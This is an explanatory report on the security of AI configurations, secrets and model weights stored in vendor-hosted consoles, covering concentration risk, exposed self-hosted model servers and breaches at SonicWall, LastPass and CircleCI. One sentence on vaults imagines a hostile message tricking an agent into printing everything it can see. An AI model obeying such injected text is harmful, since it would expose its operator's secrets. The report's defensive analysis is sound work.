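# Security of AI configurations and model weights stored in vendor-hosted consoles

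## What does a vendor-hosted AI console hold, and who can reach it?

A vendor-hosted console is a web interface and API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another), run by a supplier, that customers use to store and manage their AI configurations, keys and models. Model developers, large cloud companies and specialist hosting firms all run such consoles. Businesses use them because large models need expensive hardware and people who know how to run it. As a result, material that a business might have kept on its own servers is stored on the vendor's.

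A vendor-hosted AI console holds configuration data and model weights. Configuration data determines how an AI system behaves and what it may reach, and includes its instructions, its access rules and the passwords it uses. Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, are enough to run the model. An intruder can copy or alter either, but the damage and the defences differ.

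### What one company stores

Pellam, an invented online furniture shop, wants an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and returns. Its developers open an account on a hosted platform, which makes Pellam a tenant, a customer with a separate share of a system that many customers use. At Fireworks, a US company that hosts and trains models for other businesses, the account is the top-level container for users, models and deployments (running copies of a model). The company splits its API into a control plane, for managing accounts, models and deployments, and a data plane, which runs the models. Shoppers' questions pass through the data plane, but whoever controls the control plane decides which model answers them.

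The developers start with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. A sample in *Migrate from prompt objects*, a guide from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, begins, "You are a helpful support assistant. Be concise, accurate, and friendly." Pellam's version would be longer, with refund limits and rules for passing an angry customer to a human. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for customers, but it scheduled that feature to shut down on November 30, 2026 and told customers to move the text into their own code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does offer to store system prompts. Its *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a stored agent that bundles the model, system prompt, tools and tool connections, which the customer's program calls by an ID. Even if Pellam keeps the prompt in its own code, the vendor still receives it, because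 Pellam's program has to send it with its requests. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

The assistant has to look up the order to find out where a sofa is. Platforms provide this kind of access through tool connections, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside systems. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* post on private networks lists internal databases, private APIs, knowledge bases and ticketing systems among the things a connection can reach. A console with several of these connections therefore shows much of what Pellam's internal systems are and how they are connected.

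Most connections also need a secret, which is a password, API key or token that grants access to whoever holds it. Pellam has one for its order database and another for its fallback model provider. Programs often receive secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a platform passes to a running program. *Configure access to resources from model serving endpoints*, a guide from the data-platform company Databricks, recommends this method for hosted code that calls outside model providers. *Secrets*, from the AI platform Prime Intellect, distinguishes encrypted secrets from ordinary environment variables, which it reserves for settings that are not sensitive. That encryption protects the stored copy, but the program still needs a readable value when it runs.

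Fireworks passed secrets from its dashboard in the same way to evaluators, small programs that score a model's answers during training. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reported that an intruder at Fireworks reached environment variables from evaluation jobs. Fireworks no longer accepts new jobs of the type that used them, but existing ones keep running.

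Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* post on vaults describes a narrower exposure. The sandbox, the closed-off computer where the agent works, contains only a placeholder for the key. Anthropic's system attaches the real key at the network boundary, and only to requests to domains the customer has approved. If a hostile message tricked the agent into printing everything it can see, the output would not include the key, which would still be in the vendor's vault.

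The console also holds Pellam's access policy, the rules for which people, programs and agents may use which models, tools and data. In Fireworks' published role table, only an administrator may add users or create keys for automated accounts. But users in every role, including the most limited, can create their own API keys and see the full list of users.

Once shoppers start typing, records pile up. Under the defaults that OpenAI publishes, Pellam would leave the following with the company:

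| Stored item | How long OpenAI keeps it | Can zero data retention prevent this? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days, or longer where law or safety requires | Yes |
| Answers from the main Responses API | At least 30 days | Yes |
| Saved conversations | Until Pellam deletes them | No |
| Agents, uploaded files, searchable document stores, fine-tuning jobs | Until Pellam deletes them | No |

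Under zero data retention, the vendor does not keep customers' prompts and answers after serving a request. OpenAI grants it only on approval and excludes features designed to retain information. Anthropic likewise excludes its managed agents, whose transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. Customers have few ways to check whether a vendor keeps this promise. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, report that Dragos found a number of providers not honouring zero retention, and that OpenRouter delisted 125 endpoints advertised as offering it. This report is second-hand and takes up one line of a news list, so it deserves caution until someone documents the claim in detail.

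After some months, Pellam decides to fine-tune a ready-made model, which means training it further, on past support chats that contain names, addresses and complaints. Fireworks' *Secure Training* describes a managed service that put uploaded datasets in Google Cloud Storage and kept logs and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model, for 30 days. Fireworks has since retired dataset uploads, although customers can still list and delete old records. In the newer method, the customer's own program converts the text into tokens, the numbered word-pieces that models read, and sends them in batches that the trainer processes without storing them as a dataset. Fireworks still keeps checkpoints and logs for 30 days. Converting text to tokens doesn't keep it secret. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the list that matches numbers to word-pieces is normally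 public too, so anyone who intercepts a batch can turn it back into text.

### Weights, adapters and who owns them

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. The architecture specifies which numbers to multiply together and in what order. Fine-tuning can either change all of the weights, producing a complete new model, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that customises the base model without copying it.

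The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. For a matrix *W* in the base model, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the customised model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Fireworks can load several adapters onto one running base model, which makes customised models cheap enough for a furniture shop.

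The risks of hosting weights depend on who made them and whether they are public. A developer that rents cloud machines to train or run an unreleased large model keeps its most valuable asset on hardware that another firm owns. The same can happen on an ordinary hosting platform. Fireworks, for example, also accepts uploads of customers' own base models, including models trained from scratch. Copying is the main fear for unreleased weights, because the developer cannot cancel and reissue them as it would a stolen password. Tampering matters too, because an altered model would reach everyone who uses it.

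Pellam, by contrast, is a customer whose fine-tuned weights are stored on a vendor's platform. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, manages and stores the models that customers fine-tune on Bedrock, its model-hosting service, according to its *Encryption of custom models*. How much a thief gains from a stolen adapter depends on the base model. If the base is open-weight, the thief can download it, add the adapter and have Pellam's model. If the base is closed, the adapter will not run on its own, but it may still expose sensitive information from the fine-tuning, according to *ModeLeak*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

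The weights of an open-weight model are already public, so the only concern is tampering, where someone swaps or edits the copy that a vendor serves or that the public downloads. Hugging Face, which hosts a public library of models, had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted apps.

More than one of these situations can apply to a single assistant. If Pellam trains its adapter on an open-weight base, the adapter needs protection against both copying and tampering, but the base only against tampering.

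### The paths to the stored data

Pellam's staff sign in through the console's login page. OpenAI offers business customers single sign-on, which lets employees use their normal company login, and leaves the customer to decide who has access. Fireworks can also create a console account automatically when someone first signs in this way. This saves the administrator work, but an attacker who takes over Pellam's company login system may not need an existing console account.

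Programs connect through the API. A well-run company gives each one a service account, an identity used by a program, with its own permissions. *Service accounts*, from the French model developer Mistral, notes that the program then keeps working when an employee leaves or changes a personal key. A Fireworks service account cannot log in to the web console, but according to Fireworks' *Service Accounts*, it can use an API key to create deployments, run models and create datasets, among other things. A thief who copies the key can therefore bypass the login page and any checks Pellam has placed there, and can do whatever the key's permissions allow. Fireworks assigns a general "user" role unless the administrator picks another, whereas OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* recommends creating the account with no role and adding only what the program needs.

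Some of the vendor's employees can also reach the data. Fireworks limits access to its production systems to a small group of staff, logs that access and reviews it periodically. For certain models, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero-retention terms after written notice if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules and have people review it. If its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's retention terms. These are the vendors' own accounts, and customers can see little of the actual practice.

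Vendors' programs sometimes use their own accounts to access customers' systems. Fireworks describes an option in which the training data stays in the customer's own cloud storage and a Fireworks service account reads it there. If the storage is on Amazon's cloud, the service account presents a short-lived token issued for one customer's account, so the customer's cloud can reject a token issued for anyone else. Storage on Google's or Microsoft's cloud lacks this check. On Google's, the customer grants access directly to the Fireworks service account, and on Microsoft's, the token carries a fixed label instead of the customer's account ID.

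The permissions on such accounts can be far too wide. Unit 42 examined Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, and found that customers' training jobs ran under an account with broad default access to the customer's project. The account could create, read, write and delete storage buckets and access every table in the project's data warehouse, which is far more than a fine-tuning job needs. Google has since fixed the specific flaws the researchers reported.

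The vendor usually relies on another company's infrastructure. Fireworks' managed training service relied on Google's storage. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests to its US and European regional addresses within the chosen region. Pellam may have no contract with Google or Cloudflare, but a weakness at either can still affect it. TechRadar reported that in October an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider that hosted them.

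A tool connection can also carry data out. When the assistant sends a shopper's details to another firm's MCP server, that firm's retention rules apply to those details, as OpenAI warns its customers.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Vendors usually answer questions about this access by citing encryption, which can apply to data in three states. Encryption in transit protects data while it crosses a network, and encryption at rest protects the copy on a disk. Fireworks uses TLS 1.2 or later in transit and AES-256 at rest, both standard choices. Encryption in use would protect data while a processor works on it, but ordinary computing does not provide it.

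A Pellam shopper's question travels encrypted to the edge of the vendor's network, where the vendor or its network supplier decrypts it. The model turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, layer after layer. An ordinary processor gets meaningful results only if both sets of numbers are unencrypted, so the question, the system prompt, the base weights and the adapter are all decrypted in the machine's memory while the model runs. The vendor can encrypt the answer before sending or logging it.

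Encryption at rest stops someone who steals a disk or copies raw storage without the key. It does little against an intruder with a valid login or API key, because the service decrypts data for any request it accepts as genuine. Customer-managed keys let the customer withdraw the vendor's ability to decrypt stored data, but a job still needs decrypted data to run. Fireworks says that in its version, the key that unlocks a customer's training data exists in readable form only briefly, in memory, while a job runs. Confidential computing aims to protect data during use, with special hardware that keeps memory encrypted and proves which software is running, but the processor still works on decrypted data inside a protected area.

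## What changes when one vendor stores this for thousands of customers?

Pellam's account sits on the same platform as those of thousands of other businesses, so one break-in can hurt many of them at once, and an attacker has more to gain as the number of customers grows. The items in each account are also more useful to a thief together than separately. However, the vendor may be better at security than a furniture shop like Pellam.

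### Correlated losses

Losses are correlated when they tend to happen together. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) treats this as an obstacle for insurers, who can average out many unrelated accidents but struggle with one that affects all their customers at once.

Suppose each of 10,000 customers has a 1% chance per year of a breach that costs it $50,000. The total expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $50,000, or $5 million per year. As long as the chance stays at 1%, this figure is the same whether customers keep separate stores or one vendor holds everything.

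The spread around that average depends on whether breaches are independent. If they are, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far results stray from the average) is $50,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $0.5 million. Roughly 100 customers suffer a breach each year, and the total loss falls between $4 million and $6 million in about 19 years out of 20. If a single breach hits all 10,000 customers, the standard deviation is $500 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $50 million. Each year then has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $500 million loss.

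If the correlation between any two customers' breaches is ρ, the standard deviation for separate stores grows by a factor of √(1 + 9,999ρ). Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by ten, to about $5 million.

The all-or-nothing breach is an extreme case. A vendor that separates its tenants well might confine an intruder to a tenth of the accounts, which would cut the loss in a bad year to $50 million and the expected loss to $0.5 million. But customers of one vendor do sometimes suffer losses at about the same time. In October 2026, Mint reported that several users of OpenCode, an AI-coding service, had complained of fraudulent charges or leaked keys at about the same time. One, who had stored his keys there, found $449 in charges, and another reported $1,700. OpenCode did not respond to the reporter, so how the thieves got the keys remains unconfirmed.

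### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money will attack when the chance of success times the value of what they would steal exceeds the cost. Suppose a thief can make $2,000 from the average customer's store, though the customer loses far more because it also pays for the clean-up and loses business. A tailored attack on one customer that costs $5,000 and works one time in ten brings in $200 on average, so it loses money. A vendor with 10,000 such customers holds a pooled store worth $20 million to the thief. An attack on the vendor might cost $500,000 and work only one time in twenty, but it would bring in $1 million on average, so it would be profitable.

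Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, build a model of financial platforms on the same comparison. The attacker spends an amount *a* against a platform with total security *S*, and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−*a*/*S*). If the prize is *R*, the attacker's expected profit is that probability times *R*, minus *a*. The most profitable spend is *S* ln(*R*/*S*) when *R* is larger than *S*, and nothing otherwise. Two results follow:

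- The attacker stays away until the prize exceeds the platform's security.
- Above that point, the chance of success is 1 − *S*/*R*.

A platform with security equal to 90% of the prize therefore has a 10% chance of losing it. If the number of customers doubles and security stays the same, the chance rises to 55%. The exact figures depend on an assumed formula, but in this model the vendor has to increase its security in proportion to its customer base to keep the risk the same.

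Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, argue that large hubs attract attacks for this reason. For years, malware writers concentrated on Windows and mostly ignored Macs. One model they cite predicts that, if both systems were equally vulnerable, a rational attacker would ignore Macs until they had at least a sixth of the market. They also claim that the value of a breach grows faster than the number of users. That is plausible for a social network, where users are valuable to each other, but less so for a vault of API keys. Pellam's key does not become more valuable because a bakery's key is stored next to it. A thief may also not have time to use 10,000 keys before customers cancel them. It therefore seems better to assume that the value of a breach here grows in proportion to the number of customers, or a little more slowly.

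Small stores escape attention only if an attacker has to work on each one individually. An attacker using a program that tries every address on the internet might spend $1 per target and succeed one time in a hundred. With $2,000 in each store, the attacker would take in an average of $20 per attempt, before costs.

### Items that make each other useful

A thief who steals only a key may not know what it is for. The access policy shows what the key opens, and the system prompt may contain the name of the order database behind it and instructions for requesting a refund. Consoles keep these items close together because developers need them together.

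*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* examines servers that businesses ran themselves using Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Its author, Marr, works for Intruder, a company that sells scans for exposed systems. Of more than 2,650 Flowise servers on the internet, 92 exposed agents' workflows, prompts and connections. One revealed the whole logic of a chatbot service, including the personalities it had written for its business customers, and a list of saved credentials. Flowise hid the credentials' values, but Marr points out that an intruder might not need them, since the bot's own tools could use the credentials to fetch sensitive data. He did not test this on the live server.

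Besides the risk of holding many accounts in one place, storing these items together makes each account more valuable to an attacker. Consoles in general carry this second risk, including those that companies host themselves.

### The case for vendors

A vendor is probably less likely to suffer a breach than its customers are, although the numbers so far are based on equal odds. A security team that costs $3 million a year costs $300 per customer when 10,000 customers share it, and a furniture shop can't hire even one good specialist for that. The vendor's engineers can also fix a flaw once for everyone, and when they see an attack on one customer, they can block it for the others.

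Geer and colleagues worry about concentration but accept much of this. They cite evidence that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from security incidents, possibly because they spend less on security. Their main example of the benefits of scale is antivirus software. In one study they cite, commercial products stopped 62% of malware on first exposure and up to another 16.5% within a month, and a company with more users can spot new malware sooner. In Brolley and colleagues' model, a single platform in a large market suffers fewer successful attacks than competing platforms do, but its clients are still worse off because it charges higher fees and they can no longer spread their assets between platforms. Losing the option to spread assets matters less for Pellam, which can't easily split one assistant's prompt and keys between two vendors.

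The better-defended target also faces more attacks. Suppose a vendor stops 99.9% of attacks and faces 1,000 a year. Its chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A small company that stops only 99% but faces ten attacks has about a 10% chance. Geer and colleagues base part of their argument on this effect. However, the calculation assumes that every attack has the same, independent chance of success, whereas a competent vendor learns from the attacks it blocks. Geer and colleagues add that large systems tend to be more complex, which can leave more flaws in the code and slow down repairs. They also say that they chose their examples largely because the data were rich, and that the examples do not show that concentration always has these effects.

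### What scans of self-hosted servers found

How much safer a vendor is depends on how well its customers would secure the same data themselves. Most of the available measurements of self-hosting concern Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. Its API has no built-in password check. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but common setup instructions open it to the network, and without a firewall that can expose it to the whole internet.

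In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet's roughly four billion IPv4 addresses for open Ollama servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They found open servers at 152,137 addresses, which were online for a median of five days. On the last day, 16,059 were reachable, 53% more than on the first.

To measure patching, the researchers picked five known security flaws and tracked the addresses running versions older than each fix. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% had upgraded, and another 30% to 65% had disappeared. Some operators may have replaced an old server with a new one at another address, which the method can't detect, so the true repair rate could be higher. But new servers also kept appearing with old software. A version from 2024 was the most common over the whole year, though it lacks the fix for a flaw that can let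 an attacker run code on the server.

Other scans differ in what they count:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ollama servers that answered on a given day | Peak of 16,821 in April 2025 |
| Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | Ollama entries in a search engine for internet-connected systems | 155,423 in April 2025 |
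| SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* | Different Ollama hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108 |

The ninefold gap in April 2025 probably exists because a search engine still lists servers that have gone offline. The larger figures are poor estimates of how many servers are open at any moment.

A server that strangers can reach may still refuse their requests. Hou and colleagues sent requests without a password to samples of servers running 13 programs. About 80% of the Ollama sample answered, compared with 0.5% for Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often put in front of Ollama. The choice of program, and what it allows by default, seems to matter more than the decision to self-host. Marr sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers and got a reply from 31%. Cisco had found 18% in September 2025, but the two scans used different samples, so they can't establish the upward trend that Marr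 sees. Some of the servers he found passed requests on to paid models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so a stranger could use those models at the owner's expense.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, stresses that an open server at someone's home may lack the fraud teams, usage limits and abuse detection that large model providers have. Often nobody can identify the server's owner to send a warning.

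The scans are good evidence against careless self-hosting but much weaker evidence against careful self-hosting, because they can't detect a server behind a firewall, and nobody knows how many of those there are. Many of the exposed machines look like experiments. The most common model in the year-long scan was only 271 megabytes, and few businesses would put a model that small in front of customers. Hou and colleagues say that central platforms make patching more efficient, but they infer this from how the servers are distributed, and none of the studies measured how quickly vendors patch. The evidence favours the vendor for a small firm with nobody to look after a server, but is inconclusive for a firm with a competent security team.

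### Break-even for one customer and for society

Pellam should choose the vendor if the vendor's fee plus Pellam's expected breach losses there is less than the cost of self-hosting plus the expected breach losses from self-hosting. If a breach costs $50,000 either way, and the yearly chance is 3% with self-hosting and 1% with the vendor, moving to the vendor saves Pellam $1,000 a year in expected losses. The vendor is then worth using if its yearly fee is no more than $1,000 above the cost of self-hosting. If the two cost the same to run, Pellam should choose the one less likely to suffer a breach. Pellam's decision doesn't depend on whether 9,999 other businesses would suffer losses at the same time.

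When thousands of businesses fail together, people outside them are also harmed. Suppliers and public services that depend on those businesses may stop too, and specialists who repair the damage have less time for other victims. Mint reported in October 2026 that a surge of AI-assisted attacks was starting to overwhelm such specialists. Suppose a mass breach adds $250 million in costs to people outside the 10,000 customers. Each breach of the pooled store then costs $750 million in total, while separate stores, each with a 1% yearly chance of breach, still lose $5 million in an average year. Society gains from pooling only if the vendor's yearly chance of a breach is below 5/750, or about 0.67%. A vendor at 0.8% would save each customer $100 a year in expected losses but cost society an extra $1 million a year.

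Each new customer also makes the vendor a slightly more valuable target, which raises the risk for existing customers, but the new customer bears only a small part of that added risk. The vendor may also have less at stake than its customers. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, a platform that suffers a breach loses only its fee, while the client loses the assets. A single platform in that model spends too little on security in a small market and too much in a large one. Nobody has measured these gaps in incentives well. According to Lawfare, Harry Coker, then US national cyber director, complained that there was little research on the difference between the risks a business has reason to reduce and those society does.

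### Shared suppliers behind the vendors

Spreading customers over several vendors helps less if those vendors share suppliers such as Google's cloud or Cloudflare. Many businesses also buy their login systems from an identity provider, and almost all software includes open-source libraries. This is nested concentration, where customers can choose among many vendors, but those vendors depend on the same few suppliers one or two levels down.

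Suppose the 10,000 customers are split evenly among ten vendors, each with a 1% yearly chance of a breach. In one version, all ten vendors rely on the same cloud company, and a fifth of each vendor's risk comes from a failure there that would expose all the customers.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | Chance that all 10,000 lose in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores, independent breaches | $5 million | $0.5 million | Practically zero |
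| Ten independent vendors | $5 million | $16 million | Practically zero |
| Ten vendors with one shared supplier | $5 million | $26 million | 1 in 500 |
| One vendor, one breach hits all | $5 million | $50 million | 1 in 100 |

Pellam would have trouble telling the two ten-vendor arrangements apart, because it may never learn who supplies its vendor.

SecurityScorecard's *Redefining Resilience* identifies 150 leading technology vendors by their detectable market share, and 15 "heavy hitters" with an even larger share. Shared code can be even more widely used. In October 2026, according to Mint, organisations rushed to fix newly discovered bugs that could let attackers take over as many as 70% of the world's websites. US security agencies told companies that couldn't install the fix immediately to take their sites offline.

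Self-hosting doesn't remove these dependencies. Xu and colleagues counted each exposed Ollama server address once for every day it appeared, and ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of the total. SentinelLABS found the same compressed model format on 48% of hosts and warns that a flaw in how such models process text could affect a large share of hosts at once.

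## What did break-ins at vendors of other systems show?

Businesses stored settings and secrets with vendors long before they used AI, and intruders have broken into several of those vendors. The closest parallel to a break-in at an AI console is the 2025 theft from SonicWall, a US company that makes firewalls, which control the traffic entering and leaving a network. Customers could keep backups of their firewall settings in MySonicWall, the company's web portal. Like Pellam's console, each backup contained both access rules and credentials for other systems.

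### How the SonicWall theft came to light

In early September 2025, SonicWall noticed suspicious downloads of backup files. It published a notice on September 17, and by that evening it had added that the incident involved fewer than 5% of its firewalls, according to the notice's change log. SecurityWeek quoted the company as describing "a series of brute force attacks", in which an attacker tries many guesses until one works.

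Three weeks later, on October 8, SonicWall withdrew the estimate. Its investigation with Mandiant, an incident-response firm, had confirmed that the intruder accessed the backups of every customer who had used the cloud service. The early figure was a share of all SonicWall firewalls, while the later one covers only backup customers. SonicWall's notice does not include the number of firewalls with backups, so readers cannot calculate from it how far off the early estimate was.

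Customers had used that estimate to decide whether to act. The portal listed the serial numbers of affected firewalls, and customers who had backups but saw no serial numbers had to wait for further guidance (Paganini, 2025, *Threat actors steal firewall configs, impacting all SonicWall Cloud Backup users*). Governments passed on the early figures. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Compromised SonicWall Backup Firewall Preference Files* (2025) repeated the 5% figure on September 22. *MySonicWall Cloud Backup File Incidents* (2025), from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, still described a "subset" of files on October 14, six days after the correction. NCSC New Zealand's *MySonicWall cloud backup file incident* (2025) gave the full scope on October 15. A business that trusted the September list could have left its passwords unchanged for three weeks while a thief had its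 settings.

SonicWall has only partly explained how the intruder got in. Its final account, *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience*, mentions an API call to a specific cloud environment but does not mention brute force. A program can send guesses to an API, so both accounts may describe the same attack, but the company does not connect them. SonicWall also never disclosed when the activity began or how long it took to notice, according to Help Net Security's *SonicWall cloud backup hack was the work of a state actor*. In a lawsuit against SonicWall, one customer, Marquis Software Solutions, alleged that a code change in February 2025 made one of SonicWall's APIs exploitable, SC Media reported. As the plaintiff, Marquis has an interest in this version. If it is correct, the backups may have been open to attack for about half a year before SonicWall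 noticed.

### Why encrypted credentials did not remove the risk

A backup file is a full snapshot of a firewall, including its credentials, so that the owner can restore the same device or set up a replacement. SonicWall's notice describes three kinds of protection:

- The firewall encodes the whole file. Encoding only changes the format, and anyone can reverse it without a key.
- Inside the file, the firewall encrypts passwords and keys individually. Newer models use AES-256, and the older sixth generation uses 3DES, an ageing standard.
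- The cloud service encrypts the whole file again before storing it, but removes this layer when someone downloads the file.

The mention of an API call suggests that the intruder used the ordinary download route. If so, the service removed the outer layer of encryption for them, leaving only the encryption of individual passwords and keys.

The rest of each file was readable. TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall* lists the usual contents as including network rules, access policies and settings for virtual private networks, the encrypted links that remote staff and branch offices use. A thief could learn from them which services were open to the internet and which other systems the firewall relied on. SonicWall later marked active firewalls with internet-facing services as "high priority" for repair. A thief could probably have made much the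 same list from the files and used it to choose targets. A console that encrypts Pellam's keys but leaves its tool connections and access policy readable has the same weakness.

Attackers can't realistically get the passwords by guessing the encryption keys. With full-length keys, even 3DES takes roughly 2¹¹² steps to break. At a trillion steps a second, the search would take about 80 trillion years on average. The encryption is more likely to fail because a key leaks or a program stores it badly. Since a replacement firewall can restore the file, the means of decrypting it presumably also exists outside the original device. SonicWall doesn't explain in its notice where the keys come from, so customers can't judge this risk.

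The phrase "encrypted credentials" was true of most secrets in the files, but not all of them. SonicWall's *Essential Credential Reset* warns that the files contain some unencrypted tokens for advanced routing, which network devices use to tell each other where to send traffic. It also warns that one setting used to inspect encrypted traffic might help an intruder already on the local network intercept connections.

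### The repair work

SonicWall told customers to switch off or restrict remote management, VPN access and other connections from the internet before changing any passwords. Otherwise, an intruder who has an old password and can still reach the login page might regain the account during the forced change by setting the new password before the real user does.

Customers then had to replace every credential that the firewall had stored. SonicWall's *Remediation Playbook* sorts the work into seven groups, beginning with users' passwords and one-time login codes, and lists 18 kinds of outside system or credential to update. Many of these changes need someone else's help. For example, the two ends of a VPN share a secret, so the link fails if only one end changes it. Other credentials belong to accounts with internet providers, email services or Amazon's cloud.

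The instructions conflict in places. *Essential Credential Reset* marks routing passwords as critical and explains that some of the related tokens were not encrypted. The playbook marks routing passwords as not critical and puts them in its last, low-priority group, although its own list of outside systems puts the routers that use them under "critical". A customer who followed the playbook's order could have left some of the most exposed secrets until last.

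As a shortcut, SonicWall offered affected customers a modified settings file with random new passwords for local users, new VPN keys and reset login codes. Importing the file immediately restarted the firewall and disrupted VPNs and user access until staff reconfigured them, so SonicWall recommended importing it outside working hours. SonicWall built each file from the latest cloud backup, which might not match the settings the customer now wanted. The file also couldn't change a password at the customer's internet provider. SonicWall offered tools and support, but made customers responsible for completing the changes.

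An attack on Acquia, which sells cloud tools for websites, left customers with similar work in late 2026, because a vendor can restore its own console without repairing the connections that depend on it. DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the main tools had returned, but customers still had to replace security keys and repair the services that deploy their sites.

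### Who took the files

SonicWall announced in November 2025 that Mandiant had attributed the theft to a state-sponsored group. SonicWall named no country and published no evidence. It also said the theft was unrelated to attacks on firewalls by Akira, a ransomware group, which locks victims' data and demands payment. A state-sponsored group may want settings for later spying, so the stolen files could be harmful even if they caused no immediate damage.

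Marquis, which makes software for banks and credit unions, disputes that nobody used the files for ransomware. A ransomware attack on the company in August 2025 exposed the data of more than 670,000 people, according to TechRadar's *Marquis confirms sensitive personal data of 672,000 people stolen in ransomware attack*. Marquis claims that the attackers used stolen firewall settings, including emergency passcodes, to enter its network. SonicWall responds that there is no evidence connecting the two incidents. The attack happened before SonicWall noticed the downloads but may have happened after they began, so the dates don't settle the dispute. If Marquis is right, either more than one group had the files or the attribution is incomplete. Neither company has published enough evidence for outsiders to decide.

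### Stolen copies of encrypted data

The SonicWall files were stolen in 2025. Thieves have had longer to work on the data they took from LastPass, a password manager that stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022, an intruder stole source code and technical information from LastPass's development systems. According to the company's March 2023 account, the intruder then infected a senior engineer's home computer and recorded the engineer's master password. The engineer was one of four with access to the keys for the cloud storage where LastPass kept backups of customers' vaults, and the intruder used the password to get those keys.

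Website addresses in the vaults were readable, but usernames, passwords and notes remained encrypted with a key derived from each customer's master password, which LastPass does not hold. LastPass can limit wrong guesses on its login page, but someone with a copy of a vault can guess the master password on their own computers without limit, which is called an offline attack.

A vault's strength therefore depends on its master password and on how long each guess takes. LastPass's standard method repeated a calculation 100,100 times for every guess. A thief who could still test 100,000 passwords a second would find any of the ten billion most likely master passwords within 28 hours, but would need about 500 million years on average to find one made of twelve random letters and digits. The security researcher Wladimir Palant pointed out in December 2022 that some older accounts used only 5,000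 repetitions. For those accounts, the 28 hours would fall to less than an hour and a half.

Changing the master password after the theft does not protect the stolen copy of the vault, which still opens with the old one. The customer has to change every password stored in the vault. Anyone who has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money, so customers who stored such keys have to move the funds to a new wallet. Customers who did nothing remained exposed as the thieves worked through the vaults.

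In March 2025, US prosecutors linked the January 2024 theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency to keys that the victim had stored in an online password manager. They didn't name the company, but their description of its two breaches in 2022 matches LastPass. In December 2025, the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs traced about $35 million more from wallets that it connected to the stolen LastPass vaults, including a wave of thefts in September 2025, three years after the break-in. Such tracing relies on inference from payment patterns, and a victim may have lost a key in some other way. Also in December 2025, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined LastPass's British company £1.2 million over the breach, which affected up to 1.6 million people in the UK. The regulator said it had found no evidence that the hackers decrypted customers' passwords.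 That conflicts with the US investigators' conclusion for at least some vaults, although the regulator was judging the company's security and did not need to trace stolen cryptocurrency.

The LastPass case is most relevant to AI configurations where a person's password protects the encryption key. A modern API key is usually a long random string that a thief can't guess. But if Pellam backs up its console settings to a file locked with a memorable password, a thief who gets the file only has to guess that password to open it.

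CircleCI runs automated tests and builds for software developers, who give it environment variables, tokens and keys so that its machines can reach their systems. According to its incident report of January 13, 2023, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a session cookie, which keeps a browser signed in after the password and second login check. The engineer could create access tokens for CircleCI's live systems as part of the job, and the intruder used that ability to reach customers' data.

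CircleCI had encrypted the stolen data at rest, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from the memory of a running program. An intruder could steal keys in the same way from a console that calls Pellam's order database while Pellam's staff are asleep.

The malware infected the laptop on December 16, 2022, and the last recorded theft was on December 22. A customer reported suspicious activity on December 29, and on January 4 CircleCI told all customers to rotate every secret they had stored there. The thief therefore had working keys for at least 13 days before most customers knew. By the time of the report, fewer than five customers had told CircleCI of unauthorised access to other systems as a result. That count includes only customers who had noticed an intrusion and reported it within about three weeks of the theft. CircleCI also replaced some tokens itself, which limited how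 long they stayed useful.

### Vendor access that opens customers' systems

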